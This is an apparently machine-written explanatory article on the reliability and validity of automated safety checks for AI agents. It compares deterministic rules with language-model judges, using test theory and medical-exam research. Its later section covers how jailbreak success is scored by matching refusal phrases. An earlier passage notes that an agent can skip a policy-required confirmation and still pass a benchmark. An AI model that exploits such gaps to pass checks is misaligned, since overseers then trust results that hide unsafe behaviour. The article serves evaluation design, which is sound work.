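# Reliability and Validity in Automated Safety Checks: Deterministic Rules and Model Judges

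## The two kinds of check, and the meaning of reliability and validity

An automated safety check is a procedure that takes evidence about an AI system and returns a verdict without waiting for a person. The check is a safety gate if its verdict decides whether something may proceed, such as a code change, a release, an agent's action or a certificate. Developers build gates from either deterministic checks or judges. A deterministic check is a fixed program, such as a text pattern, a unit test or a rule over the state of a database, that always gives the same verdict for the same input. A judge is a language model that reads an output or a record of actions together with a written policy and returns a verdict or a score. Psychologists and educational testers have studied the errors of tests and examiners for more than a century, and much of their vocabulary applies to both kinds of check.

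### One release, two checks

Suppose a team is about to release a customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent talks to customers and can cancel orders, exchange items and record returns by writing to the shop's database. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before recording a return. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of such agents in which a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money.

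The check in *τ-bench* is a rule. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database exactly matches a goal state that a person wrote in advance, and whether the agent's messages contain the figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are true. This works because the researchers rewrote each customer's instructions until the policy allowed only one end state, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. But the goal state doesn't record whether the agent asked the customer first. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could issue a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still get full marks.

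A model judge would work from the transcript and the policy. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a design for build-time tests of agents, proposes giving the judge the agent's answer, the relevant tool results and an explicit rubric, and asking for a structured verdict that cites its evidence. Such a judge could catch the missing confirmation however the conversation ran, but it could also return a different verdict if run again on the same transcript. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, while model-based checks handle nuance but are non-deterministic and need to be calibrated against human judgments. In its refund example, rules check the refund's status and size, and a model uses a rubric to assess whether the agent explained the outcome clearly.

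The qualities the team should want in a check depend on who will rely on the result. In continuous integration (CI), the practice of testing every code change automatically before merging or releasing it, an engineer with a failed build wants to know within minutes whether the latest change broke something. An outside auditor has to reconstruct the verdict later from records. Customers and regulators act on a certificate without seeing any transcripts, sometimes after the developer has changed the agent.

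### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score T is the average score an item would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement, and E is the difference between the score on a given occasion and T. E averages to zero by definition, because any nonzero average would already be part of T. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, applies this to language models by treating a response like a person sitting an exam, the rubric like the exam paper, and the judge like the person who marks it.

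The equation also covers pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge passes a conversation in 80% of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the true score T is 0.8. Each run returns either 1 or 0, so its error is either +0.2 or −0.8. On average, these errors are largest for conversations with a true score near 0.5, where a pass and a fail are about equally likely, and they are zero for conversations that the judge always passes or always fails.

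Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between items:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

Suppose a judge scores conversations from 0 to 10, with errors whose standard deviation is 1. In a batch whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 4 for the true scores and 1 for the errors, so reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The team then improves the agent, its conversations become more alike, and the standard deviation of the true scores falls to 1. Reliability drops to 0.5, although the judge is as noisy as before.

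*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) correctly explains a reliability coefficient of 0.7 as 70% true quality difference and 30% measurement error, but then takes low values as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that the coefficient also depends on the spread of the items scored, and the arithmetic above supports this objection. In the extreme case, a gate that passes everything has no observed variance and therefore no reliability coefficient, however consistent its verdicts are.

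The word "true" is also misleading, because the definition does not refer to safety. If a judge passes a polite but unconfirmed return in 95 runs out of 100, the true score of that conversation is 0.95, even though the judge was wrong in those 95 runs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to judges, assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Systematic error is part of T, so rerunning the judge does not reveal it.

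### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the safety property in question. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) follows a definition, agreed by three professional associations, that attaches validity to an interpretation and use of the scores. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The shop's database rule is a good measure of whether the agent left the right records, but the same rule, with the same output, is a poor measure of whether the agent followed the returns policy.

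Some theorists define validity only as whether a test measures what it should, and treat what people do with the scores as a separate matter. Sireci and Benítez reply that the evidence has to justify the actions based on the scores, because those actions are what affect people. For gates, their position is easier to defend than the narrower definition, because a gate's score has little use beyond deciding whether to release the agent or hold it back.

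A check can cover too little of the property, as the database rule does with confirmation. It can also respond to things unrelated to the property, as a judge does if it gives long, courteous replies higher marks. To find these faults, a domain expert can mark which clauses of the policy the check covers. Researchers can alter the evidence that ought to matter and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Most directly, they can compare the check's verdicts with gold labels, which are reference verdicts that usually come from people and contain mistakes of their own.

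Steadiness and correctness come apart in both directions. Suppose a conversation with an unconfirmed return deserves 3 out of 10 for following the policy, and the pass mark is 5. Four imaginary checks each score it five times:

| Check | Five scores | Average | Runs that let it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable and right | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Repeatable and wrong | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 5 of 5 |
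| Right on average, erratic | 1, 5, 3, 0, 6 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Wrong on average, erratic | 9, 4, 10, 7, 10 | 8 | 4 of 5 |

The row of tens corresponds to the database rule when someone reads that rule as a measure of policy compliance. The erratic check that averages 3 has what the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, calls "trueness". The JCGM defines this as the closeness of the average of an endless run of measurements to a reference value, and notes that it is unrelated to random error. But a team whose gate runs once gets a single score, not the average, and two of those five scores would have released the agent.

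### Determinism, reliability and auditability

Engineers often call a check "reliable" when they mean that it is deterministic or that they could defend it to an auditor. A check can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

Determinism means that the same input gives the same output. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework that scores an agent's recorded tool use by fixed rules, states this as a formal property: re-scoring an identical trace under an identical configuration always yields an identical score. Identical conditions can be hard to reproduce. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of test harnesses, discusses *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. *τ²-bench* replays an agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment before checking the result. Users have reported that tools whose answers depend on the time can change the replayed messages,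 so a check written in code is not deterministic if its output depends on the clock.

A reliable check shows little error across all the conditions that should not matter, such as the run, the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge model. Testers call each such condition a facet. Metrologists make a related distinction. JCGM defines repeatability conditions as repeat measurements with the same procedure, operators and equipment over a short time, and reproducibility conditions as those in which the places, operators and measuring systems differ. A deterministic check can still be unreliable. A text pattern that searches for the word "refund" is deterministic, but its verdict changes if the agent writes "your money back" instead. If wording should not matter, that change is error. A judge that scores a conversation 8.1 one day and 8.3 the next is not deterministic, but with a pass mark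 of 5 the difference does not affect the verdict.

A check is auditable if another party can see why it gave its verdict and can repeat it. A classifier with frozen weights may be fully deterministic but still give an auditor only a number. A judge can be partly auditable without being deterministic. If the team has stored the prompt, model version, evidence and reply, an auditor can confirm that the cited evidence exists and rerun the judge several times to see how consistent its verdict is. *AgentTrustCI* also distinguishes auditability from determinism, noting that a pinned version and a low sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's word choice) improve auditability but do not guarantee identical responses. An auditor should treat the judge's written reasons with some suspicion because, as Flynt notes, a model's explanations do not always reflect the reasoning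 behind its answer.

### Noise in the agent and noise in the check

Even a deterministic check will not make a gate's results steady, because the agent's behavior also varies. In *τ-bench*, the task and the database code stay the same across attempts, but random sampling of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages can alone change the outcome. Yao and colleagues measure this variation with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, even if the check itself never varies.

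If a build passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday with no change to the code, the agent may have behaved differently (system noise), or the judge may have returned a different verdict on much the same behaviour (checker noise). To detect checker noise, the team can save a transcript and run the check on it again, since any disagreement between the verdicts comes from the checker. To isolate system noise, the team can run the agent repeatedly and score every transcript with a check that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript.

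Checker noise and system noise call for different responses. A team can reasonably try to average out checker noise, because it is a defect in the instrument. But system noise is part of the agent's behaviour, so an agent that skips the confirmation in one conversation out of ten will skip it for roughly one customer in ten. A team that reruns the build until it passes is hiding a safety finding. Flynt argues that with deterministic scoring, any change in score between model versions comes from the agent's behaviour and not from the evaluator. That is true, but behaviour also changes through sampling alone, so one run of each version cannot show whether the new one is worse.

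### False passes, false blocks and precision

A gate can make two mistakes. A false pass is an unsafe item that it lets through, and a false block is a safe item that it stops. Suppose gold labels mark 100 of 1,000 conversations as unsafe, and a judge gets one in ten wrong among the safe and the unsafe alike:

| | Gate passes it | Gate blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (900) | 810 correct passes | 90 false blocks |
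| Unsafe (100) | 10 false passes | 90 correct blocks |

Precision is the share of a check's alarms that are correct. Here the judge raises 180 alarms and 90 are right, so precision is 50%, even though the judge classifies 90% of conversations correctly. Precision also depends on how common unsafe items are. With only 10 unsafe conversations in the 1,000, the same judge would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and precision would fall to about 8%. It therefore helps to report error rates separately for safe and unsafe items. Zhu recommends this for each line of a judge's checklist, because these rates, unlike a reliability coefficient, describe the judge directly.

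Rules also make both mistakes, but in a pattern. The shop's database rule passes every unconfirmed return that ends in the right database state. False blocks can be harder to recognise. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in *τ²-bench* after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. That was a false block only if the airline would have welcomed the loophole, and the goal state does not record this.

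The common advice is to prefer rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a deterministic check wherever one exists, and a judge only for criteria that no mechanical check can verify. *AgentTrustCI* would start a judge off in an advisory role, where its disagreement with a rule's rejection prompts an investigation but does not overturn the rejection. This advice is sound when the rule covers the whole property. The shop's team is in a more awkward and probably more typical position, because its rule is consistent but doesn't check the confirmation, while its judge does check the confirmation but may return different verdicts on the same transcript. The team has to decide when the gain in validity justifies the noise.

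## How random error limits validity

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how random error weakens the correlation between two measurements. The shop's team can use his formula to calculate how noisy a judge can be before a more consistent but narrower rule becomes the better measure of policy compliance.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose a panel of experts with unlimited time graded every conversation for how well the agent followed the returns policy, and their grades, Y, contained no error. Testers call the correlation between a check's scores and a criterion like Y a validity coefficient. It is 1 if the scores plotted against the grades fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. A validity coefficient is only part of the evidence that a score justifies a decision, but it is the part that random error affects in a predictable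 way.

The derivation starts from the equation for an observed score, X = T + E. For every conversation, safe or unsafe, the error E averages zero over repeated runs. It is therefore uncorrelated with Y, and all the covariance between X and Y comes from the true score T:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, Y)

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. Dividing both sides by SD(X) × SD(Y), and rewriting the right-hand side in terms of the correlation between T and Y, gives:

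corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × SD(T) / SD(X)

Since reliability is Var(T) / Var(X), the fraction at the end is the square root of reliability:

observed validity = true-score validity × √reliability

True-score validity is the correlation the check would have if the team could average infinitely many runs. Random error makes the observed correlation lower, an effect testers call attenuation. Because no correlation exceeds 1, a check's observed validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. According to *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, validity in practice usually falls well below this limit.

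Validity is proportional to the square root of reliability, so random error reduces validity by a smaller percentage than it reduces reliability. If only 40% of the variance in a judge's scores is real, the scores still have 63% of the validity they would have without random error.

Noise also affects comparisons between groups. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* makes this point in response to psychologists who had assumed that poor reliability matters only for correlations. Suppose a new version of the agent is really half a standard deviation better than the old one. A judge with a reliability of 0.40 shrinks that difference to 0.5 × √0.40, or about 0.32 standard deviations of the judge's scores. The team needs about two and a half times as many conversations to detect the improvement as it would with a perfectly reliable judge.

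### A steady rule against a noisy judge

Suppose the shop's database rule has a reliability of 1.0 but a validity of only 0.55, because it does not check the confirmation. The judge, which does, has a true-score validity of 0.90, but the reliability of a single run is 0.40. The judge's observed validity is then:

0.90 × √0.40 = 0.57

So even though more than half the variance in its scores is noise, the judge is very slightly the better measure. The break-even reliability, at which the two checks have the same observed validity, is:

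(0.55 / 0.90)² = 0.37

If the judge's reliability is below 0.37, a single run indicates policy compliance less accurately than the rule does. This break-even reliability rises quickly as the judge's true-score validity falls. If that validity were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the judge would need a reliability of 0.62 to match the rule. If it were 0.55 or less, even a perfectly reliable judge would not outperform the rule.

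I would not want a release to hang on the difference between 0.57 and 0.55.

With 200 labelled conversations, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.05, so a team could easily rank the two checks in the wrong order.

Because reliability depends on how much true scores vary across conversations, the comparison can also change as the agent improves. If the variance of the true scores halves, the judge's reliability falls to 0.25 and its observed validity to 0.45, even if its true-score validity stays at 0.90. A team that chose the judge based on the break-even calculation may need to repeat the calculation a few months later.

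Real gold labels contain errors too, so the formula needs another factor, the square root of the labels' reliability. A label reliability of 0.81 would multiply both coefficients by 0.9, giving 0.51 for the judge and 0.50 for the rule. The break-even point stays the same provided the labellers' errors are unrelated to those of either check. That condition fails if, for instance, the labellers saw the judge's verdicts before writing their own.

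### Averaging several runs

The team can buy reliability by running the judge several times and averaging the scores. The true score is the same in every run, so Var(T) does not change. If the errors are independent, averaging k runs divides the error variance by k. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one run:

reliability of k averaged runs = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

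For three runs of the judge, this is (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67, and the judge's validity rises to 0.90 × √0.67, or 0.73. Further runs help less and less:

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Averaging can also make a judge more valid than the rule when a single run falls below the break-even point. A judge with a single-run reliability of 0.15 has a validity of 0.35, but averaging four runs raises its validity to 0.58, just above the rule's. Rerunning the rule doesn't improve its validity, because the rule has no random error to remove.

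*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of estimating a student's true score from repeated tests. In a population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a student, Sue, takes three equivalent tests, each with an error variance of 25, and scores 70, 75 and 85. The best estimate of Sue's true score is 74.6, below the plain average of 76.7, because very high scores are more likely to contain lucky errors. The uncertainty around the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with about 4.5 after one test.

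Another student, Richard, scores 70, 75 and 10. If the errors had a variance of 25, scores this far apart would occur less than once in a billion. Mislevy and colleagues conclude that the usual reasoning does not apply to Richard and that the examiner needs to find out what happened. The same goes for a judge whose scores usually vary by a point but which returns 7, 8 and 1 on one transcript. The average of 5.3 would clear a pass mark of 5 and hide the score of 1, which somebody ought to look into.

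### What the formulas assume

Both formulas depend on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition is correct for every purpose, and that investigators have to choose one that suits how they will use the scores. In their example, an investigator wants to know how stable candidates' rankings would be with different questions on a different day, but computes a coefficient from a single sitting. That coefficient leaves out the variation between days, so it probably overstates reliability. The judge's 0.40 has the same limitation if it comes only from rerunning one prompt on one model, since the team may later change either. Generalizability theory extends the classical model to several such sources of error at once.

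The Spearman-Brown formula also requires errors to be independent between runs. Averaging does not remove systematic mistakes, which are part of the reason true-score validity in the example is 0.90 rather than 1.

A correlation is a summary of how well a straight line fits all the scores, whereas a gate only has to put each conversation on the correct side of a pass mark. Two gates can have the same correlation with safety and make very different mistakes. Suppose each of them checks 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are unsafe:

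| | False passes | False blocks | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about blocking | 67 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Quick to block | 10 | 126 | 0.55 |

A shop worried about unauthorised returns would want the gate that is quick to block, while a team that needs to release several times a day might not be able to tolerate 126 false blocks. The validity coefficient doesn't help them choose, so they also need the rates of false passes and false blocks.

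When verdicts are pass or fail, the average of three is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and the gate has to convert it back into a pass or a fail by majority vote. The Spearman-Brown figure applies to the average, not to the majority vote, which treats two passes the same as three.

### When higher reliability lowers validity

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger argued that a more reliable test can be less valid, although the attenuation formula seems to imply otherwise. She named this problem the attenuation paradox. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes the conclusion "Reliability is paradoxical", where a property of a test is paradoxical, in Loevinger's sense, if validity does not always rise with it.

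Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, worked out one way in which making a test more reliable can make it less valid. If all the questions are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who gets one right gets them all right, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test is perfectly consistent but sorts people into just two groups, however finely their abilities differ. Tucker calculated that a test of 100 equally difficult questions correlates best with ability when the correlation between questions is below 0.3.

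In *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, Linacre (1996) simulated giving a test of 40 right-or-wrong questions to 1,000 groups of 114 people, with a wider spread of ability in some groups than in others. Over most of the range, validity rose with reliability roughly as the attenuation formula predicts. In the most varied groups, reliability kept rising but validity fell, because the test had only 41 possible scores to represent a very wide range of abilities.

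For a gate, a score that sorts cases into only two groups is less of a defect than it is for an examination, since the gate has only two verdicts to give. What matters is whether the split falls between safe and unsafe conversations. Redundant questions are a more serious problem. The Personality Project, a teaching site on psychological measurement, sets out formulas for a test of k questions with an average correlation r between questions and an average correlation v between each question and the criterion:

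internal consistency = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

validity = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Internal consistency is given by the Spearman-Brown formula, with questions in place of runs. Raising r increases internal consistency, but it lowers validity if the answers' correlation with safety stays the same, because r is also in the denominator of the validity formula. Suppose a judge answers ten questions about each conversation, and each answer correlates 0.3 with safety. If the questions cover different clauses of the policy and correlate 0.2 with one another, internal consistency is 0.71 and validity is 0.57. If the team replaces them with ten variations on whether the agent was polite and clear, which correlate 0.6 with one another, internal consistency rises to 0.94 and validity drops to 0.38.

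This is consistent with the attenuation formula, which holds true-score validity fixed and changes only the amount of error. Replacing the questions changes the true score itself, so a team that raises a reliability coefficient by measuring something narrower may lower validity. Reducing random error while measuring the same thing can only improve validity.

Psychometricians disagreed about how much the attenuation paradox mattered. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied to Loevinger that the ordinary correlation coefficient was the wrong tool for discussing it, because the relation between scores and ability is curved. With a coefficient that allows for the curve, the paradox still appears, but over a smaller range. Lord also thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. Tucker was similarly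 cautious about acting on the 1946 result. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* quotes his advice that it was "safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

Lord was probably right about the tests of the time, whose questions were rarely consistent enough for Tucker's effect to appear. His more lasting point is that any overall validity coefficient averages very different cases. He thought it mattered most how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person. For a gate, this means looking at its error rates near the pass mark.

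Lord's reply does not solve the redundancy problem. In *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions*, Clifton (2020) traces conflicts between reliability and validity to systematic error that several questions share. This error makes the questions agree with one another, so a coefficient based on agreement counts it as consistency. For example, one imaginary scale has five questions about gender and four about hair colour. The questions correlate 0.95 within each set and not at all between the sets. The scale's internal consistency is 0.87, which many researchers would call very good, although the total score measures nothing.

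Clifton finds trade-offs between reliability and validity in the content, construction, difficulty, scoring, order and analysis of questions, and argues that researchers usually favour reliability even though they officially give validity higher priority. Clifton proposes that reviewers require researchers to declare in advance how they will rank the two. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* similarly criticises choosing questions by how much they add to internal consistency, and cites a review that found researchers often reported only an internal consistency coefficient as evidence about their scales.

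A team that tunes a judge's prompt faces the same temptation, because it can measure agreement between runs in an afternoon, while collecting gold labels takes weeks. Suppose the team replaces "Did the agent follow the returns policy?" with "Does the agent's message contain a question before the return?" The change might raise reliability from 0.40 to 0.90 but lower true-score validity from 0.90 to 0.60. The validity of a single run would stay at 0.57. Averaging three runs would raise validity to only 0.59 with the new question, compared with 0.73 with the original, because averaging reduces random error but not the systematic error that the new question introduces.

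### Whether validity needs reliability

Many textbooks treat reliability as a precondition of validity. *To Check or Not to Check?* objects to a recent version of this rule that appears in a checklist for evaluating questionnaires. It argues that raising reliability can lower validity when a questionnaire covers several distinct aspects of something. The educational researcher Pamela Moss made the best-known challenge to the rule in 1994, when she asked whether there can be validity without reliability.

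The question arose because American schools were experimenting with essays, projects and portfolios in place of multiple-choice tests. Linn, Baker and Dunbar had warned in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* that these would compare badly with standardised tests if officials gave great weight to efficiency, reliability and comparability from year to year. They thought testers had too often stressed reliability to the detriment of validity. This tension is especially clear with portfolios. Schutz and Moss (2004) write in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* that the richer the material readers receive, the harder it is to get acceptable agreement between them.

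Readers normally score pieces of work separately, without conferring, and testers count their disagreements as error. Moss proposed an alternative that draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Readers who know the setting would consider all of a candidate's work together, propose interpretations, and challenge one another's with evidence from the work. They would treat disagreement as a reason to return to the evidence. Moss wanted to keep standards but replace agreement between isolated readers with a reasoned, documented argument. *An integrative approach to portfolio evaluation* describes judges who tried this for the first time in a project on licensing American teachers. They discussed several sources of evidence about each candidate before reaching a conclusion.

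Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, answered that whether validity requires reliability depends on what Moss meant by "reliability". If it means only particular statistics, such as the correlation between raters or a coefficient of internal consistency, then validity is possible without it, because those statistics do not suit every problem. But if it means that the evidence is credible enough to support the conclusion, validity requires it. Someone who uncritically accepts misleading, unrepresentative or fraudulent evidence may reach the right conclusion by luck, but that conclusion is not valid.

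Mislevy concedes most of what Moss needed, and his answer is more useful than hers for automated checks. Moss's procedure relies on readers who can give reasons and change their minds. When two runs of the same judge disagree about a transcript, the disagreement comes without reasons and mostly indicates that the case is near the judge's borderline. But disagreement between two policy experts may mean that the policy is ambiguous, and averaging their scores would conceal this. An auditor with a week and a few dozen transcripts could work as Moss suggests, but a gate that has to return a verdict within minutes of a code change cannot, so its developers need other evidence that a single verdict is credible.

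### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have faced a similar choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between timed stations, performing tasks such as closing a wound or taking a patient's history. At each station, an examiner either ticks off a list of specific actions or rates the whole performance on a few broad scales. The checklist resembles a rule and the overall rating resembles a judge, but an examiner still has to decide whether the candidate performed each action on the checklist, so it has random error that a database rule does not.

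Overall ratings did better than checklists in an early comparison. In 1996, Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating. Consistency across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the ratings alone. The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the overall ratings that followed the checklist raised this to 71%.

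We can use the attenuation formula to estimate how much of that gap noise could explain. Explained variance is the square of a correlation, so it rises in proportion to reliability. If the checklist's reliability had been 0.89 instead of 0.79, it would have explained about 66% of the variance, still short of 71%. The surgeons' overall ratings were less noisy, but they probably also measured some skill that the checklists missed. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 53 residents.

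Later evidence is more mixed. A systematic review from 2015 covered 45 studies that used both methods in simulated clinical tasks, and pooled their reliability coefficients where it could:

| Consistency between | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.81 (21 studies) | 0.78 (23 studies) |
| Stations | 0.69 (10 studies) | 0.80 (10 studies) |
| Items on the form | 0.66 (4 studies) | 0.92 (6 studies) |

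Raters agreed with one another about equally well with either method. Overall ratings were more consistent across stations, perhaps because they reflect general skill, while checklists reflect knowledge of a particular procedure. The high figure for items on the rating form deserves less weight, because an examiner who forms one impression of a candidate and marks every scale to match would also produce a high figure. Clifton describes this kind of shared error. The two methods usually had similar evidence of validity, and their scores correlated 0.76.

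Some results favour checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 45 doctors (15 interns, 15 residents and 15 consultants) scan the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. An expert marked the images with a checklist and an overall rating, without knowing who had made them, and a second expert also marked ten of the scans. Agreement between the two experts was 0.95 for the checklist and 0.61 for the overall rating. Yet the scores correlated almost equally with the doctors' seniority, at 0.74 for the checklist and 0.76 for the rating.

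Much as in the shop's dilemma, the steady checklist and the noisier overall rating are about equally valid in a single use. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability gives a true-score validity of about 0.76 for the checklist and 0.97 for the overall rating. If those figures were right, averaging three experts' overall ratings would raise validity to about 0.88, while averaging checklist scores from more experts would barely help. But the reliability figures come from only ten scans, and 0.97 is implausibly high for a correlation with something as crude as seniority.

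The checklist's consistency also came partly from how the researchers added up the marks. The experts graded each feature of each image from 1 to 5 and gave 0 for any missing image. When Nielsen and colleagues used mean scores instead of totals, agreement between the experts fell from 0.95 to 0.66. Much of the original agreement probably came from counting which images were present, which two experts can hardly disagree about.

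The rater's experience also affects reliability. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, filmed 12 students at four stations, where they haltered a cow, bandaged a horse, sutured skin and dressed for surgery. Six experienced raters and six novices watched every film. They completed a checklist of 8 to 40 yes-or-no items and then rated six to eight broader aspects of the performance. Reliability was 0.76 for the experienced raters' checklists and 0.86 for their overall ratings, compared with 0.42 and 0.70 for the novices. The checklist did not make the inexperienced raters dependable, contrary to a common assumption. However, the raters always completed the checklist first, which may have made their overall ratings more consistent.

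Read and colleagues calculated how adding stations would change reliability, which tests the Spearman-Brown formula. With one experienced rater per station, doubling the stations from four to eight would raise the reliability of the overall ratings from 0.69 to 0.81, almost exactly as the formula predicts. For checklists, the formula predicts a rise from 0.51 to 0.68, but the study's fuller model gives only 0.63. Part of the checklist error came from raters who were persistently harsh or generous towards particular students, and adding stations does not remove that error if the same rater marks them all.

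Good design can narrow the difference between the methods. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* reports that, in simulated pediatric emergencies, agreement between raters exceeded 0.9 with both a checklist and a rating scale whose levels had written descriptions.

Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, recommend using both kinds of score. They compared the two for 93 medical students in Saudi Arabia across 20 stations. The variance the scores shared ranged from 35% at one physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment. When the scores disagree, Khan and Khan would base the decision to pass or fail a student mainly on the checklist and use the overall rating for borderline cases. Their data do not establish that this is the right way round, because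 the same examiner gave both scores at each station and the study had no independent measure of the students' competence to show which score was more accurate.

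## What deterministic checks can decide and what they miss

A program that fills in a checklist makes none of an examiner's random errors, so the main doubt about a deterministic check is its validity. It can settle a safety property outright only if that property is a fact about the material the program reads. Otherwise it settles a related fact, and someone has to find out how often the two go together. Developers mostly use five types of check, which read different things:

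| What the check reads | What it can settle | What it only approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Text, for set patterns | Whether a known password appears in a message | Whether the agent gave the password away in other words |
| The format of an output | Whether a tool call has all the required fields | Whether the agent should be making that call |
| The results of unit tests | Whether code gives the expected result on the tested inputs | Whether it behaves correctly on other inputs |
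| Source code, without running it | Whether a file contains a direct call to a banned function | Whether the running program can reach that function some other way |
| A proposed action and the current state | Whether the action breaks a rule about recorded facts | Whether the records are true, or the customer understood |

### Text patterns and refusals

One text check in *AgentTrustCI* rejects an agent's answer if it contains an identifier, such as "SKU-42", that appears nowhere in the results of the agent's tool calls. This catches invented identifiers but passes an answer that attaches a real one to the wrong product. Another check rejects any answer that contains the name of a restricted field. It misses an answer that discloses the field's contents without naming the field, and it can block a refusal that names the field to explain what the agent may not share.

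Safety researchers have used text patterns most often to count refusals. AdvBench, a 2023 set of harmful requests, came with a list of thirteen phrases that models often use to refuse. If a reply contained none of them, the program counted the jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse) as a success. *HarmBench* (2024) compared this method with human labels and pointed out that it mainly detects refusals. The method can therefore count a reply as a success even if the reply is no use to an attacker.

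*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compared phrase matching and eight other automated methods with human ratings. Five people rated how fully the jailbreak had worked in 1,361 replies, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average, the largest bias of the nine methods. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. The researchers traced this to jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. In a model with its safety training removed, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

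Phrase matching is better at the narrower job of detecting refusals, although its accuracy varies with the replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and counterparts that are dangerous. On replies where the human annotators agreed with one another, phrase matching agreed with them 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a language model that classifies refusals and harmful content. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies models refusing to help cybersecurity defenders, a set of refusal patterns matched the majority human label on only 80.0% of 200 replies and overcounted refusals.

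Phrase matching can also count too few refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), it found refusals in 53.5% of one model's replies to dangerous XSTest requests, while WildGuard found them in 97.5%. Nobody labelled those replies by hand, but the 44-point gap is far larger than WildGuard's disagreement with people in the other XSTest comparison. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as reproducible and, on XSTest, close to human judgement, but acknowledges that it undercounts refusals by base models, which have not yet learned the stock phrases.

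Phrase matching did worst when researchers used it furthest from its original purpose. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, looked for unfulfilled requests among 4.2 million training examples. On a sample with human labels, the AdvBench list found 4.1% of them and WildGuard found 94.1%. Across the whole collection, 81% of the list's hits were replies that a model judge had classed as compliant in all five of its runs, because phrases like "I cannot" are common in ordinary answers. The list failed partly because it was written to score jailbreaks, whereas Glass and Miron also counted replies that correctly said a passage did not contain the answer.

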